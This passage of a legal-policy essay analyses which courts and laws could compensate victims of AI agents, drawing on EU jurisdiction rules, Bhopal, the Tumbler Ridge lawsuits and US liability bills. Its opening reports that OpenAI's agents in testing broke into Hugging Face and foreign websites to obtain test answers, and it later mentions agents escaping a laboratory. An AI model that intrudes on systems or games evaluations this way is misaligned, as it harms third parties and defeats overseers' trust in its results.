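OpenAI says its staff needed eight more days to link its agents to the break-in. The location and owner of a reactor are known when an accident happens, but an exclusive-liability scheme for AI cannot start until someone identifies the developer.

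The words "easily could have caused" make the decision harder still, because honest experts could disagree for months about whether they apply. Many developers download software from Hugging Face, so an intruder with that much access might have planted malicious code and done damage far beyond the company. But the agents were after test answers and took little private data.

A threshold based on actual harm is clearer, but it can be slow to apply because someone has to add up the damage first. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Nothing made public so far suggests that the intrusion came close to meeting it.

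Each side would also argue for whichever classification suited it. A developer would deny that a critical occurrence had taken place after a small loss, to avoid strict liability, but would insist that one had after a huge loss, to limit its liability. Victims would do the reverse, much as both sides at Rocky Flats changed their positions when it helped their case. Giving a regulator the final word, as the Act does with extraordinary nuclear occurrences, would shorten the dispute but would not settle it immediately. The NRC took about a year to rule on Three Mile Island, even though it had written criteria and radiation is measurable. A regulator whose decision no court can review would also be an obvious target for regulatory capture.

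Congress could avoid much of this by separating the choice of court from the finding of catastrophe, as it did for nuclear claims in 1988. A simple trigger, such as 50 claims over the same model in the same month, could send the cases to one federal court immediately. The developer's home district would be a better choice than the place of the incident, because agents running in one state can damage computers in many others. The judge could decide later, with evidence, whether strict liability and the limit applied. The statute should specify that claims continue under ordinary state law if those rules don't apply.

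## A victim in another country

OpenAI's agents also reached computers outside the United States. Stanciuc reports that California's complaint lists the German site DseWiki and Australian government websites, from which the agents took data. California's suit won't compensate the sites' operators. Each operator could sue OpenAI in California, where the company is at home, or try a court in its own country.

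In California they could sue under the same state and federal hacking statutes as Hugging Face. The federal statute covers a foreign computer if its use affects US commerce. US courts generally hear claims by friendly foreign governments too. But both victims would have to prove a loss, which may be hard if the agents only copied data and left the sites working.

Australian courts can hear a claim against a foreign company over damage suffered in Australia. Under a 1990 ruling by the country's High Court, they should decline a case only if they are a "clearly inappropriate" forum. OpenAI would struggle to show that they are one for a claim over an attack on the Australian government's own websites. Jurisdiction over a claim about the German site depends partly on European law.

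### Which European court can hear the case

*Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Brussels I Recast, sets out which EU country's courts can hear a civil case. Suppose a Dutch marketing company's AI agent wipes the stock records of a shop in Munich.

Under the basic rule, claimants sue a defendant where the defendant is domiciled. For a company, that is where it has its registered office, headquarters or main place of business. The shop can therefore sue in the Netherlands.

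In tort cases the shop can also sue in "the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur". The European Court of Justice interpreted that phrase broadly in 1976, when a Dutch plant nursery complained that a French mine was dumping salt into the Rhine. The court held that the nursery could sue either where the mine released the salt or where the salt caused damage. On that reading, the Munich shop can sue in Munich.

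If the agent also damaged the owner's shops in Vienna and Milan, the Munich court could probably award only the German loss, under a rule that the Court of Justice developed in a 1995 libel case. The owner would have to sue in the Netherlands to claim all the losses at once. The rule is inconvenient for the owner, but it also weakens forum selling, because a court that attracts claimants can award them only their local losses.

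The other limit concerns purely financial harm. A Dutch company had overpaid for shares because of a Czech lawyer's drafting error. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the company could not sue at home merely because the money had left its Dutch bank account. A business whose AI agent agrees to a bad deal abroad may have the same problem.

Consumers have more protection. Someone in Munich who subscribes to a shopping agent for private use can sue the company in Munich if it does business in Germany or directs its business there. The company can sue the subscriber only in Germany, and it normally cannot use its terms of service to choose a different court in advance. But these rules cover only "the other party to a contract", so they don't help an outsider whose computer the agent damages.

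If the defendant is based outside the EU, the consumer rules still apply, but each country uses its own rules on jurisdiction for torts. German courts can hear claims over torts committed in Germany, which would probably include the intrusion at DseWiki if the affected computers were there. German law also allows some suits against a foreign company only because it has property in Germany. France goes further and lets its citizens sue almost anyone in French courts, and Brussels I Recast extends this right to everyone domiciled in France. DseWiki could therefore probably sue in Germany, but might have to collect the money in California.

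### How the EU gives victims a local defendant

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), reduces that problem for some victims. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026 (corrected from December 9), and it expressly counts software as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless.

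As EUbusiness' *New EU product liability rules enter into force* (2024) notes, more and more products on the EU market come from manufacturers elsewhere. The Directive keeps those manufacturers liable but adds others inside the EU:

- the importer, which first supplies the product in the EU;
- the manufacturer's authorized representative, which has a written mandate to act for it;
- a company that stores and ships the product, if the EU has neither an importer nor a representative.

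If the victim can't identify any of these, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them or its own supplier within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

The Directive helps the victim by providing a defendant to whom Brussels I Recast applies in full, though it doesn't say which court hears the claim. Suppose a student in Lyon buys an agent from a US developer through its Irish subsidiary, and a defect makes the agent delete all the photographs on her computer. If the subsidiary counts as the importer, she can sue it in Lyon for the cost of restoring them and enforce the judgment in Ireland.

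This works less well when a developer sells directly over the internet and has no presence in the EU. A subscription isn't shipped from a warehouse, so the student would need to find a representative of the developer. The EU's AI Act requires many foreign AI providers to appoint a representative for regulatory purposes, and that representative could perhaps count under the Directive too.

Once the student presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has, including the agent's log. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, much as the Canadian tribunal drew an inference against Air Canada. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and her case is likely to be right.

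### Losses and victims outside the Directive

Only human beings can claim, for themselves or through someone acting for them. A company, a charity or the Australian government cannot. The Directive also covers only certain losses:

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Covered |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Deleted family photographs | Yes |
| Private messages copied but not damaged | No |
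| A shop's deleted stock records | No |
| Machinery used only for work | No |
| The price of an unwanted purchase | No |

The Directive excludes property only if it is used *exclusively* for professional purposes, so a freelancer who uses one laptop for work and for films can claim for the laptop. The freelancer cannot claim under the Directive for client files on the same laptop. A person whose messages an agent copied may still have a claim under EU data-protection law.

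The Directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so there may be nobody liable under it for harm caused by a hobbyist's agent. It allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", for victims when nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent.

A person harmed by the July 2026 intrusion couldn't have claimed under the Directive even if it had already applied. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither put the product on the EU market nor put it into service there, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. A claimant could argue that an agent operating on a German server had been put into service in Germany, but that stretches the definition of the term, which is based on a product's first commercial use in the EU. The Directive is therefore much better suited to harm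 by faulty agents that people buy than to harm by agents that escape from a laboratory.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped some of the people whom product liability leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The proposal covered claims that a developer or user had been at fault, and both individuals and companies could have relied on it. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI produced.

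Without it, the Munich shop has to prove fault and causation under German law, and a similar shop in Milan under Italian law. The rules on evidence differ, and German courts order much less disclosure than American ones. But the withdrawal probably hurt the shop less than it seems. An agent that collects product listings would hardly count as high-risk, so the shop would have had no new right to see the log. For AI systems that aren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

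### When a US court has power over an outsider

A company is usually at home where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. A court in another state can normally hear a claim against it only if the claim arises from or relates to something the company deliberately did in that state.

*Ford v. Montana* (2021) concerned how close that link must be. Markkaya Gullett died in Montana when a tire on her Ford Explorer failed. Ford had built the car in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington state, and later owners brought it to Montana. Ford argued that only a state where it had designed, built or first sold the car could hear the case. The Supreme Court disagreed. Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same model in Montana, and the Court held that the claim was related to that business even though the business had not caused the crash.

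This helps the Texas shop against the California developer whose agent overwrote its records. If the developer sells the same agent widely in Texas, it would have a weak objection to a Texas court just because this copy went to a customer in California. A small developer with no Texas customers would have a stronger objection.

*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) applied similar principles to software and a foreign defendant. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought clothes online from his phone. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, had secretly installed tracking software on the phone and built a profile of him. Shopify replied that it treated Californians like everyone else. The full Ninth Circuit held that California's courts could hear the case anyway, because Shopify had allegedly installed the software knowing that the phone was in California.

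By that reasoning, a foreign company whose agent enters a Californian's computer cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent enters computers everywhere. The word "knowingly" is difficult to apply to agents. Shopify allegedly knew where Briskin's phone was, whereas an agent looking for exposed passwords may break into a server without anyone at the company knowing which country the server is in. The ruling also binds only federal courts in the western states.

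Because OpenAI is at home in California, neither case is much of an obstacle for foreign victims who sue it there, but they face a different obstacle.

### Bhopal and the power to send victims away

Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, a US court can decline a case that it has power to hear if a foreign court would be much more convenient. The judge asks whether the other court is available and adequate, and then weighs factors such as the location of the witnesses, the applicable law and the public interest of each country. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which arose from a plane crash in Scotland, the Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of a US court deserves less weight than a local claimant's. Lower damages abroad normally don't count against dismissal unless the foreign remedy amounts to no remedy at all.

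In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by an Indian subsidiary of the US company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. Lawyers filed about 145 suits in the United States, and the federal courts assigned them all to Judge John Keenan in New York. India passed a law giving itself the exclusive right to represent the victims and sued there too. The legal scholar Marc Galanter gave evidence for India that Indian courts could not handle such a case.

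Keenan dismissed the suits in 1986 and sent the victims to the Indian courts, on three conditions. Union Carbide had to accept those courts' jurisdiction, pay any judgment they reached by fair procedures, and provide evidence under the broad American disclosure rules. An appeals court kept only the first condition. It thought New York law already provided for enforcing foreign judgments, and that a duty to disclose should bind both sides.

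India had asked for more than $3 billion but settled in 1989 for $470 million. Before interest, that was roughly $800 for each of the more than half a million people who eventually received compensation. No court held a trial on whether the American parent company was liable.

The victims had a forum and received some money through it, so the gap was partial. It arose because the New York court judged India's courts adequate in principle without making sure that they could deliver a usable remedy. Such dismissals often end the prospect of a trial. The law professor David Robertson surveyed lawyers in the 1980s about 85 dismissed cases and found that fewer than 4 percent had reached trial abroad, though some of the rest settled and the survey is old.

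### British Columbia sues in San Francisco

On September 21, 2026, another foreign government, British Columbia, sued in a US court over deaths in its own territory. The case concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge on February 10 that killed eight people and wounded 27 others, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). The AI product in the case was a chatbot, and a person carried out the shooting, but a foreign victim of an AI agent could face the same dispute about where to sue.

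OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and she opened another. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that its leaders refused, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The province wants money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

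Victims had already made the same choice of court. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived being shot three times, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March but soon withdrew the case and joined others suing in federal court in San Francisco. By the time 30 more plaintiffs joined, there were 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

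Their lawyer, John Rice, explains the move in an interview, *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026). Canada limits compensation for pain and suffering to about C$475,000, even for catastrophic injuries, while California generally has no limit. Parents in British Columbia can recover almost nothing for a child's death, because the law mainly compensates for lost financial support. The largest punitive award in a Canadian civil case is C$1.5 million, which would have little effect on a company of OpenAI's size.

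OpenAI asked the court to send the victims' cases to British Columbia. It argued that a California court cannot summon the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). It also wrote that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating local companies, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

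The province itself then weakened that second argument by choosing the California courts. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the shooter. India's participation as a plaintiff didn't keep the Bhopal cases in New York, but British Columbia has a better argument about the evidence than India had. Union Carbide could say that people in India had run the plant, whereas OpenAI itself made the disputed decision here.

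When Canadian news companies sued OpenAI in Ontario over its use of their articles, OpenAI took the opposite position and argued that the United States was the better forum. The Ontario court disagreed and let the case continue against six OpenAI companies, according to *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), written by the news companies' law firm. OpenAI's two positions can be consistent because the evidence differs between the cases, but they show why it makes sense to be somewhat suspicious of a defendant's claims about which forum is more convenient.

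Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's request by early December. On December 3 she refused to keep the shooter's conversations sealed as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had refused to give the province those records before it sued.

If Corley sends the cases to Canada, the victims will have capable courts but much smaller claims. That would be a worse remedy but not a gap like the one in Bhopal. The same dismissal could do more harm to victims in a country with slow courts and few lawyers who can afford to take on a large AI developer.

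### Collecting a judgment abroad

The EU adopted Brussels I Recast partly so that judgments from one member state could be recognised and enforced faster in another, as the European Parliament's *Jurisdiction, recognition and enforcement of judgments in civil and commercial matters* (2012) explains. A Munich judgment is enforceable in Dublin without a separate court declaration. But a judgment against OpenAI's American company can't automatically be enforced against the property of its Irish subsidiary, so DseWiki might still have to collect in the United States.

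Under a California statute, the state's courts generally enforce a foreign judgment for money if the procedure was fair and the foreign court had a proper link to the defendant. Damage to a computer in Germany might well be a sufficient link, but a claimant's French citizenship alone probably would not. The statute doesn't cover fines, taxes or orders to change conduct. A German or Canadian court could order OpenAI to test its agents more safely, but the statute would not require a California judge to enforce that order. Foreign claimants who want such an order therefore have a good reason to sue in California from the start.

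Courts in other countries also resist enforcing some American judgments. In 1992 Germany's highest civil court enforced the compensation in a California judgment but refused to enforce $400,000 in punitive damages.

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is a treaty that requires its members to enforce many of one another's civil judgments. It binds the EU and the UK. The United States signed it in 2022 but does not appear to have ratified it. The Convention also fits AI agents poorly, because its main rule for torts covers only death, physical injury and damage to *tangible* property, and only when the act that directly caused the harm occurred in the country that gave the judgment. If a London company's agent deletes a Munich shop's records, a German judgment for the shop would fall outside this rule because the loss is data and the company acted in London. The shop might then have to rely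 on ordinary English law to collect.

### An international claims body

No one seems to have made a detailed proposal for an international body that would hear claims over AI agents. Governments have created such bodies for other harms. The United Nations Compensation Commission paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. It could pay them because the Security Council had already held Iraq liable and took a share of its oil revenue. No comparable source of money exists for AI, and the Security Council would be unlikely to impose one on the United States or China, which can both veto its decisions.

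The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is a closer model. A country that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, even if the country was not at fault. If the governments can't agree, either can demand a claims commission. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million without a commission.

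A similar treaty for AI would let Australia claim compensation from the United States for what OpenAI's agents did. It would help DseWiki less than a government victim, because DseWiki would need Germany to take up its claim and might have to accept whatever settlement Germany reached. The United States would also have to accept liability for private companies' tests, and it has little reason to do so while most leading developers are American.

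Governments could achieve part of this without a treaty. Each could require every developer that sells agents in its territory to accept the jurisdiction of its courts and carry insurance there, so that a victim would not have to collect damages abroad. Such a rule could cover a developer's unreleased models as well as its products, but it would not bind a developer that sells nothing in the country.

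## Who would decide under the current liability proposals

US lawmakers and advocacy groups have proposed several sets of liability rules for AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. The proposals differ on who should pay for harm, but all would leave victims' claims to existing courts. A few clauses in each proposal determine whether and where a victim can sue, and whether a contract can send the case to arbitration.

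### Two model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for disasters. The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat those models as products and requires no minimum loss. Both are July 2026 model bills for state legislatures, and no state appears to have enacted either.

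Under the first bill, victims could sue alone or as a class in "any court of competent jurisdiction". That phrase gives no court new power. A victim could sue in a state court that has jurisdiction over the developer, and the developer could often remove the case to federal court if the two sides came from different states. The state's attorney general could also seek an injunction and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm disrupted critical infrastructure.

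In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues for strict liability because victims "can't prove what they can't see", meaning the design and safety decisions made inside the developer's offices. But victims would have to prove the total harm, which is also hard to see, because the bill applies only above a threshold, such as 100 deaths within twelve months from one developer's models.

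Suppose an agent that manages hospital medication orders contributes to 125 deaths, 25 in each of five states with this law. Every family has to show that the agent caused at least 100 deaths, so each state's court has to examine deaths in the other four states. If one court counts only 98, the families there lose their strict-liability claims while families elsewhere win on the same evidence. The Price-Anderson Act largely avoids this problem for nuclear accidents by letting defendants move every claim to one federal court, but a state legislature can't authorize that.

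The threshold for property damage is $1 billion, which is more than the combined losses of 11,000 businesses that each lost $90,000, as the Texas shop did. The shop would have to use its existing claims, which the bill expressly keeps. That provision is valuable because courts argued for years over whether the landowners at Rocky Flats could still sue under state law after failing to prove a nuclear incident.

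The product-liability bill would suit the shop better. It has no clause about courts and works through the state's existing product law. The developer, the distributor and the deployer could each owe the full amount if they helped cause the harm, whereas the strict-liability bill exempts independent deployers. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for six years, and a judge could draw an inference against a developer that failed to produce them. The shop might still lose, because product law in many states doesn't compensate a business for purely financial loss, and the bill leaves unclear whether deleted records count as damaged property.

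Both bills also apply far beyond the state that adopts them. The strict-liability bill applies if someone accessed the model from the state, which would be true of almost any popular model in every state. The other bill applies to any developer with more than $25 million in annual AI revenue from the state, even if the harm happened elsewhere. These clauses can't give a court power over an out-of-state company, and the US Constitution also requires a real connection between a dispute and the state whose law the court applies.

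The bills probably would not stop forced arbitration. The first voids contract terms that require arbitration, and the second voids terms that "predetermine the forum". But the Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce most arbitration agreements, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down state rules that single out such agreements. A user who accepted a developer's terms could still end up in arbitration.

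### A federal claim for some victims

The U.S. Congress can limit its arbitration statute, as it did in 2022 for claims of sexual assault and harassment. The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, tries to do the same for AI. It would create a federal claim over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and dangerous defects. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so losing business records would count.

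The bill lets claimants sue in a federal trial court but doesn't say they can sue only there. State courts can normally hear federal claims unless Congress clearly excludes them. A claimant could therefore sue in a Texas state court, but the defendants could remove the case to federal court because the claim arises under federal law. Federal judges would probably decide most of these cases.

The Texas shop might not be allowed to sue. The bill lets the US attorney general, state attorneys general, "an individual" and "a class of individuals" sue. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that "individual" in a statute on torture meant a human being, not an organization. If judges read this bill the same way, a shopkeeper who trades in her own name could sue, but not if she had turned the shop into a company. Hugging Face could not sue either. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the bill's main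 sections are titled "harm to business or consumer" and it defines "person" to include companies.

The clause on contracts has a similar weakness. It bans terms that waive a right or rule out "any forum or procedure". An arbitration clause rules out the courts, so the sponsors probably meant to cover it, but the bill never mentions arbitration. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court sent customers to arbitration even though a consumer law required companies to tell them they had a right to sue and voided any waiver of their rights. The Court reasoned that Congress hadn't clearly barred arbitration. Durbin and Hawley could fix both problems with a short amendment.

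The bill's best idea is to make the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Suppose the agent that damaged the shop's records came from a foreign developer with no US business. The California marketing company would then be liable for the developer's mistakes, and could try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that did nothing wrong. The EU's Product Liability Directive treats importers similarly. The weakness of this approach is that a small deployer may also be unable to pay.

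Before making a product available in the United States, foreign developers would also have to appoint someone there to receive legal papers. That would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but the bill doesn't say that an appointment gives a US court power over the developer. A foreign company that hadn't made its agent available in the United States would not have to appoint anyone, even if the agent broke into American computers.

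Existing state claims would survive unless they conflicted with the act, and states could add stronger protections. The act would apply to every case filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier. People harmed in July 2026 could therefore try to use it. OpenAI would point out that parts of the act judge a product as it was "at the time of sale or distribution", and that the company had not sold the research model.

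PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill only as introduced. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley or another senator would then have to reintroduce it.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much longer draft, the Trump America AI Act, on March 18, 2026. Its liability rules closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), developers would face claims for carelessness, defects and broken warranties, and deployers that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system would be liable as developers. Contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

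Federal courts could hear these claims under the general rule for cases that arise under federal law. The draft says that it does not preempt any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", which would protect the shop's negligence claim in Texas. Two years after enactment, it would also repeal Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post.

Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when she released it, and it remains far from becoming law. It combines AI liability with copyright, child safety and the electricity costs of data centers, so senators who like its liability rules may still vote against it.

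### How preemption can remove a remedy

Two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could no longer regulate AI development or penalize developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". They could still enforce general laws, including those that protect consumers and children. The framework does not propose a federal claim for injured people or a forum to hear one.

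Suppose a thief uses a California developer's agent to steal $90,000 from the Texas shop and then disappears. Suppose also that a Texas statute makes developers pay for thefts their agents carry out, so the shop sues the developer. If Congress has preempted that statute, the shop can still file its case in state or federal court. Either court will have jurisdiction over the developer but will have to dismiss the case, because no law lets the shop recover.

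If "penalize" in the proposal covers only fines, victims could still claim damages. The law firm Proskauer reads the proposal as shielding developers from liability when other people misuse their models, but finds the shield's precise limits unclear because general laws would still apply. In the claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, OpenAI could describe the shooting as a third party's unlawful conduct, and the families could reply that negligence is a general law.

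The Supreme Court has reached opposite results on whether older federal statutes block state-law claims. Plutonium from the nuclear fuel plant where Karen Silkwood worked contaminated her and her apartment. In 1984 the Court ruled that her estate could seek punitive damages under state law, even though only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The Court found it hard to believe that Congress had silently taken away every remedy for injured people. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient needed emergency surgery after a catheter burst in his artery. The Court held that the device's federal approval barred his state-law claims over its design and label, even though Congress had provided no other way to get compensation.

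The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. The medical device statute expressly preempts state "requirements", and the Court read that word to include the duties that judges enforce in negligence cases. A bill that preempts state rules on AI development should therefore specify whether ordinary claims for damages survive. If Congress wants to end those claims, it can first create another forum for them, as it did for vaccines.

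### From a three-year ban to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, did include such a statement in the draft they released in June 2026. Under the draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The ban would end after three years and would expressly exclude common-law remedies, general laws, and state rules on how people use and deploy AI, so the Texas shop could sue as it can now.

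California's two lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion would probably survive too. OpenAI might argue that a court order about how it tests models amounts to state regulation of development. But both suits rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every business in California.

The draft would require the largest developers to hire outside auditors. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that these auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. If a careless auditor approved a dangerous model and the developer then went bankrupt, the victims could not sue the auditor, and the draft offers them nothing in place of that claim.

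Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, split evenly between the parties, introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees that day. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, rather than block all state laws on model development. General laws would remain in force.

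The FRONTIER Act would punish violations but wouldn't compensate anyone. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and for up to 90 days on a full finding. A developer could challenge a suspension only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and could then appeal to the federal appeals court there.

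The Washington court is the only exclusive forum in any of these proposals, and it is for developers. A company whose model the secretary suspends gets a hearing and can go to court, but a hospital that asks the secretary to suspend a dangerous model and gets no answer appears to have neither option. The US Commerce Court had the same imbalance between railroads and shippers. The imbalance would do less harm here, since the Washington court hears many other kinds of case and victims could still claim damages elsewhere.

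Trahan has since changed her position on preemption. On November 19 she called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will control the House from January, so her version has a better chance than it did in July. If it became law, judges would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". That could be difficult if a state required fewer audits than the federal law but faster incident reports.

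| Proposal | Who may sue | Court and law | Forced arbitration | Existing state claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-liability model bill | Victims, classes, state attorney general | Any court with jurisdiction; state law | Banned, but federal law probably overrides the ban | Kept | Not enacted |
| Product-liability model bill | Anyone who can sue under the state's product law | The courts that hear product cases now; state law | Not named, though forum clauses are void | Kept | Not enacted |
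| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, classes of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Federal court, probably state courts too; federal law | Not named, possibly banned | Kept unless they conflict | Introduced September 2025 |
| Blackburn's draft | Private claimants and public authorities | Federal courts at least; federal law | Waivers of rights void | General law kept | Draft, March 2026 |
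| White House framework | Nobody gets a new claim | No change of court; state law, with limits | Not covered | General laws kept, some AI laws preempted | Recommendations, March 2026 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Victims get no new claim | No change of court; state law | Not covered | Common-law claims kept | Replaced in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal and state attorneys general, for penalties | Washington, D.C., only for emergency orders; state law for damages | Not covered | General laws kept | In House committees |

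### The case for national rules

Supporters of preemption have a good argument about development, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. If California required one safety test and Florida a different one, the developer would have to pass both, and people in the other 48 states would live with rules that their representatives had not chosen. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* promises one standard in place of "a patchwork of state regulations", and the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* connects the issue to competition with China. Florida's request that a local court restrict research in California shows that the concern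 is real.

The argument is weaker for damages. Carmakers already pay different amounts in Texas and Ohio for the same loss, and an AI developer could do the same without building two models. Still, verdicts influence design. If a Texas jury finds an agent defective because it can delete files without asking, the developer will probably add a confirmation step for everyone.

Making liability uniform nationwide would therefore require a federal standard and a federal claim that replaced state claims. None of these proposals offers that. The AI LEAD Act creates a federal claim but lets states go further, while the White House framework restricts state law without creating a claim. Replacing state claims would be defensible if the federal claim were at least as easy to use, and especially if businesses like the Texas shop could bring it. Even then, a single federal law would not ensure uniform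 decisions, just as federal patent law did not before 1982, when rulings differed by region.

Broad preemption has also been unpopular in Congress and the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress that November to oppose a similar ban. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter" after the June draft came out, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

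The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission requested comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Courts would ultimately decide that question, but Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. Broadband Breakfast notes that none of the administration's main actions is a statute. A developer that relied on one of them to defeat a victim's claim would have a much weaker case than one that relied on an act of Congress.

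### Guidance in Britain and Singapore

Britain and Singapore have so far relied on guidance. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on liability for AI harm in July 2026. In its January draft, the taskforce took the view that an AI system can't be liable because it isn't a legal person, and that people and companies can be held responsible under ordinary contract and negligence law. Judges often take such statements seriously but don't have to follow them.

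Guidance on liability also can't give an English court power over a foreign developer, so a victim would still depend on the existing rules about which foreign defendants the English courts can summon. Another open question is whether downloaded software counts as a product under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987. If it does, a person injured by a defective agent would not have to prove carelessness.

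Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what their agents can access, keep people accountable for the agents, and settle in advance which company is responsible for what. A company that followed this advice would be easier to sue, because its records would show who was in charge. But the framework creates no right to compensation and no forum for claims, so a victim would have to sue in the ordinary courts under existing law.

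### Agents with no traceable principal

All the US bills assume that the victim can find a developer or a deployer. That will sometimes be impossible, for example if someone runs an agent on rented servers under a false name, or abandons it while it still has money to pay for computing.

The strict-liability model bill partly addresses this problem for models that anyone can download. A developer that releases one would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions. Victims would only need to identify the model, which experts might be able to do even if nobody knew who had run it. This rule would not help with smaller losses like the Texas shop's.

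*Charter of the AI Forest*, a forthcoming article by Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and co-authors, compares AI agents to dogs and sorts them by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to an owner (Legal Theory Blog, *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest*, 2026). A Pomeranian is fairly safe and has an owner, while a wolf is dangerous and has none. The model is the Charter of the Forest, a medieval English law that required people living in the royal forests to have three claws cut from their dogs' front feet, so that the dogs could not chase the king's deer, and fined those who did not comply.

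Boddy and co-authors propose a "digital collar" for agents with owners, showing what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. The Texas shop could read the collar in its server records and know whom to sue.

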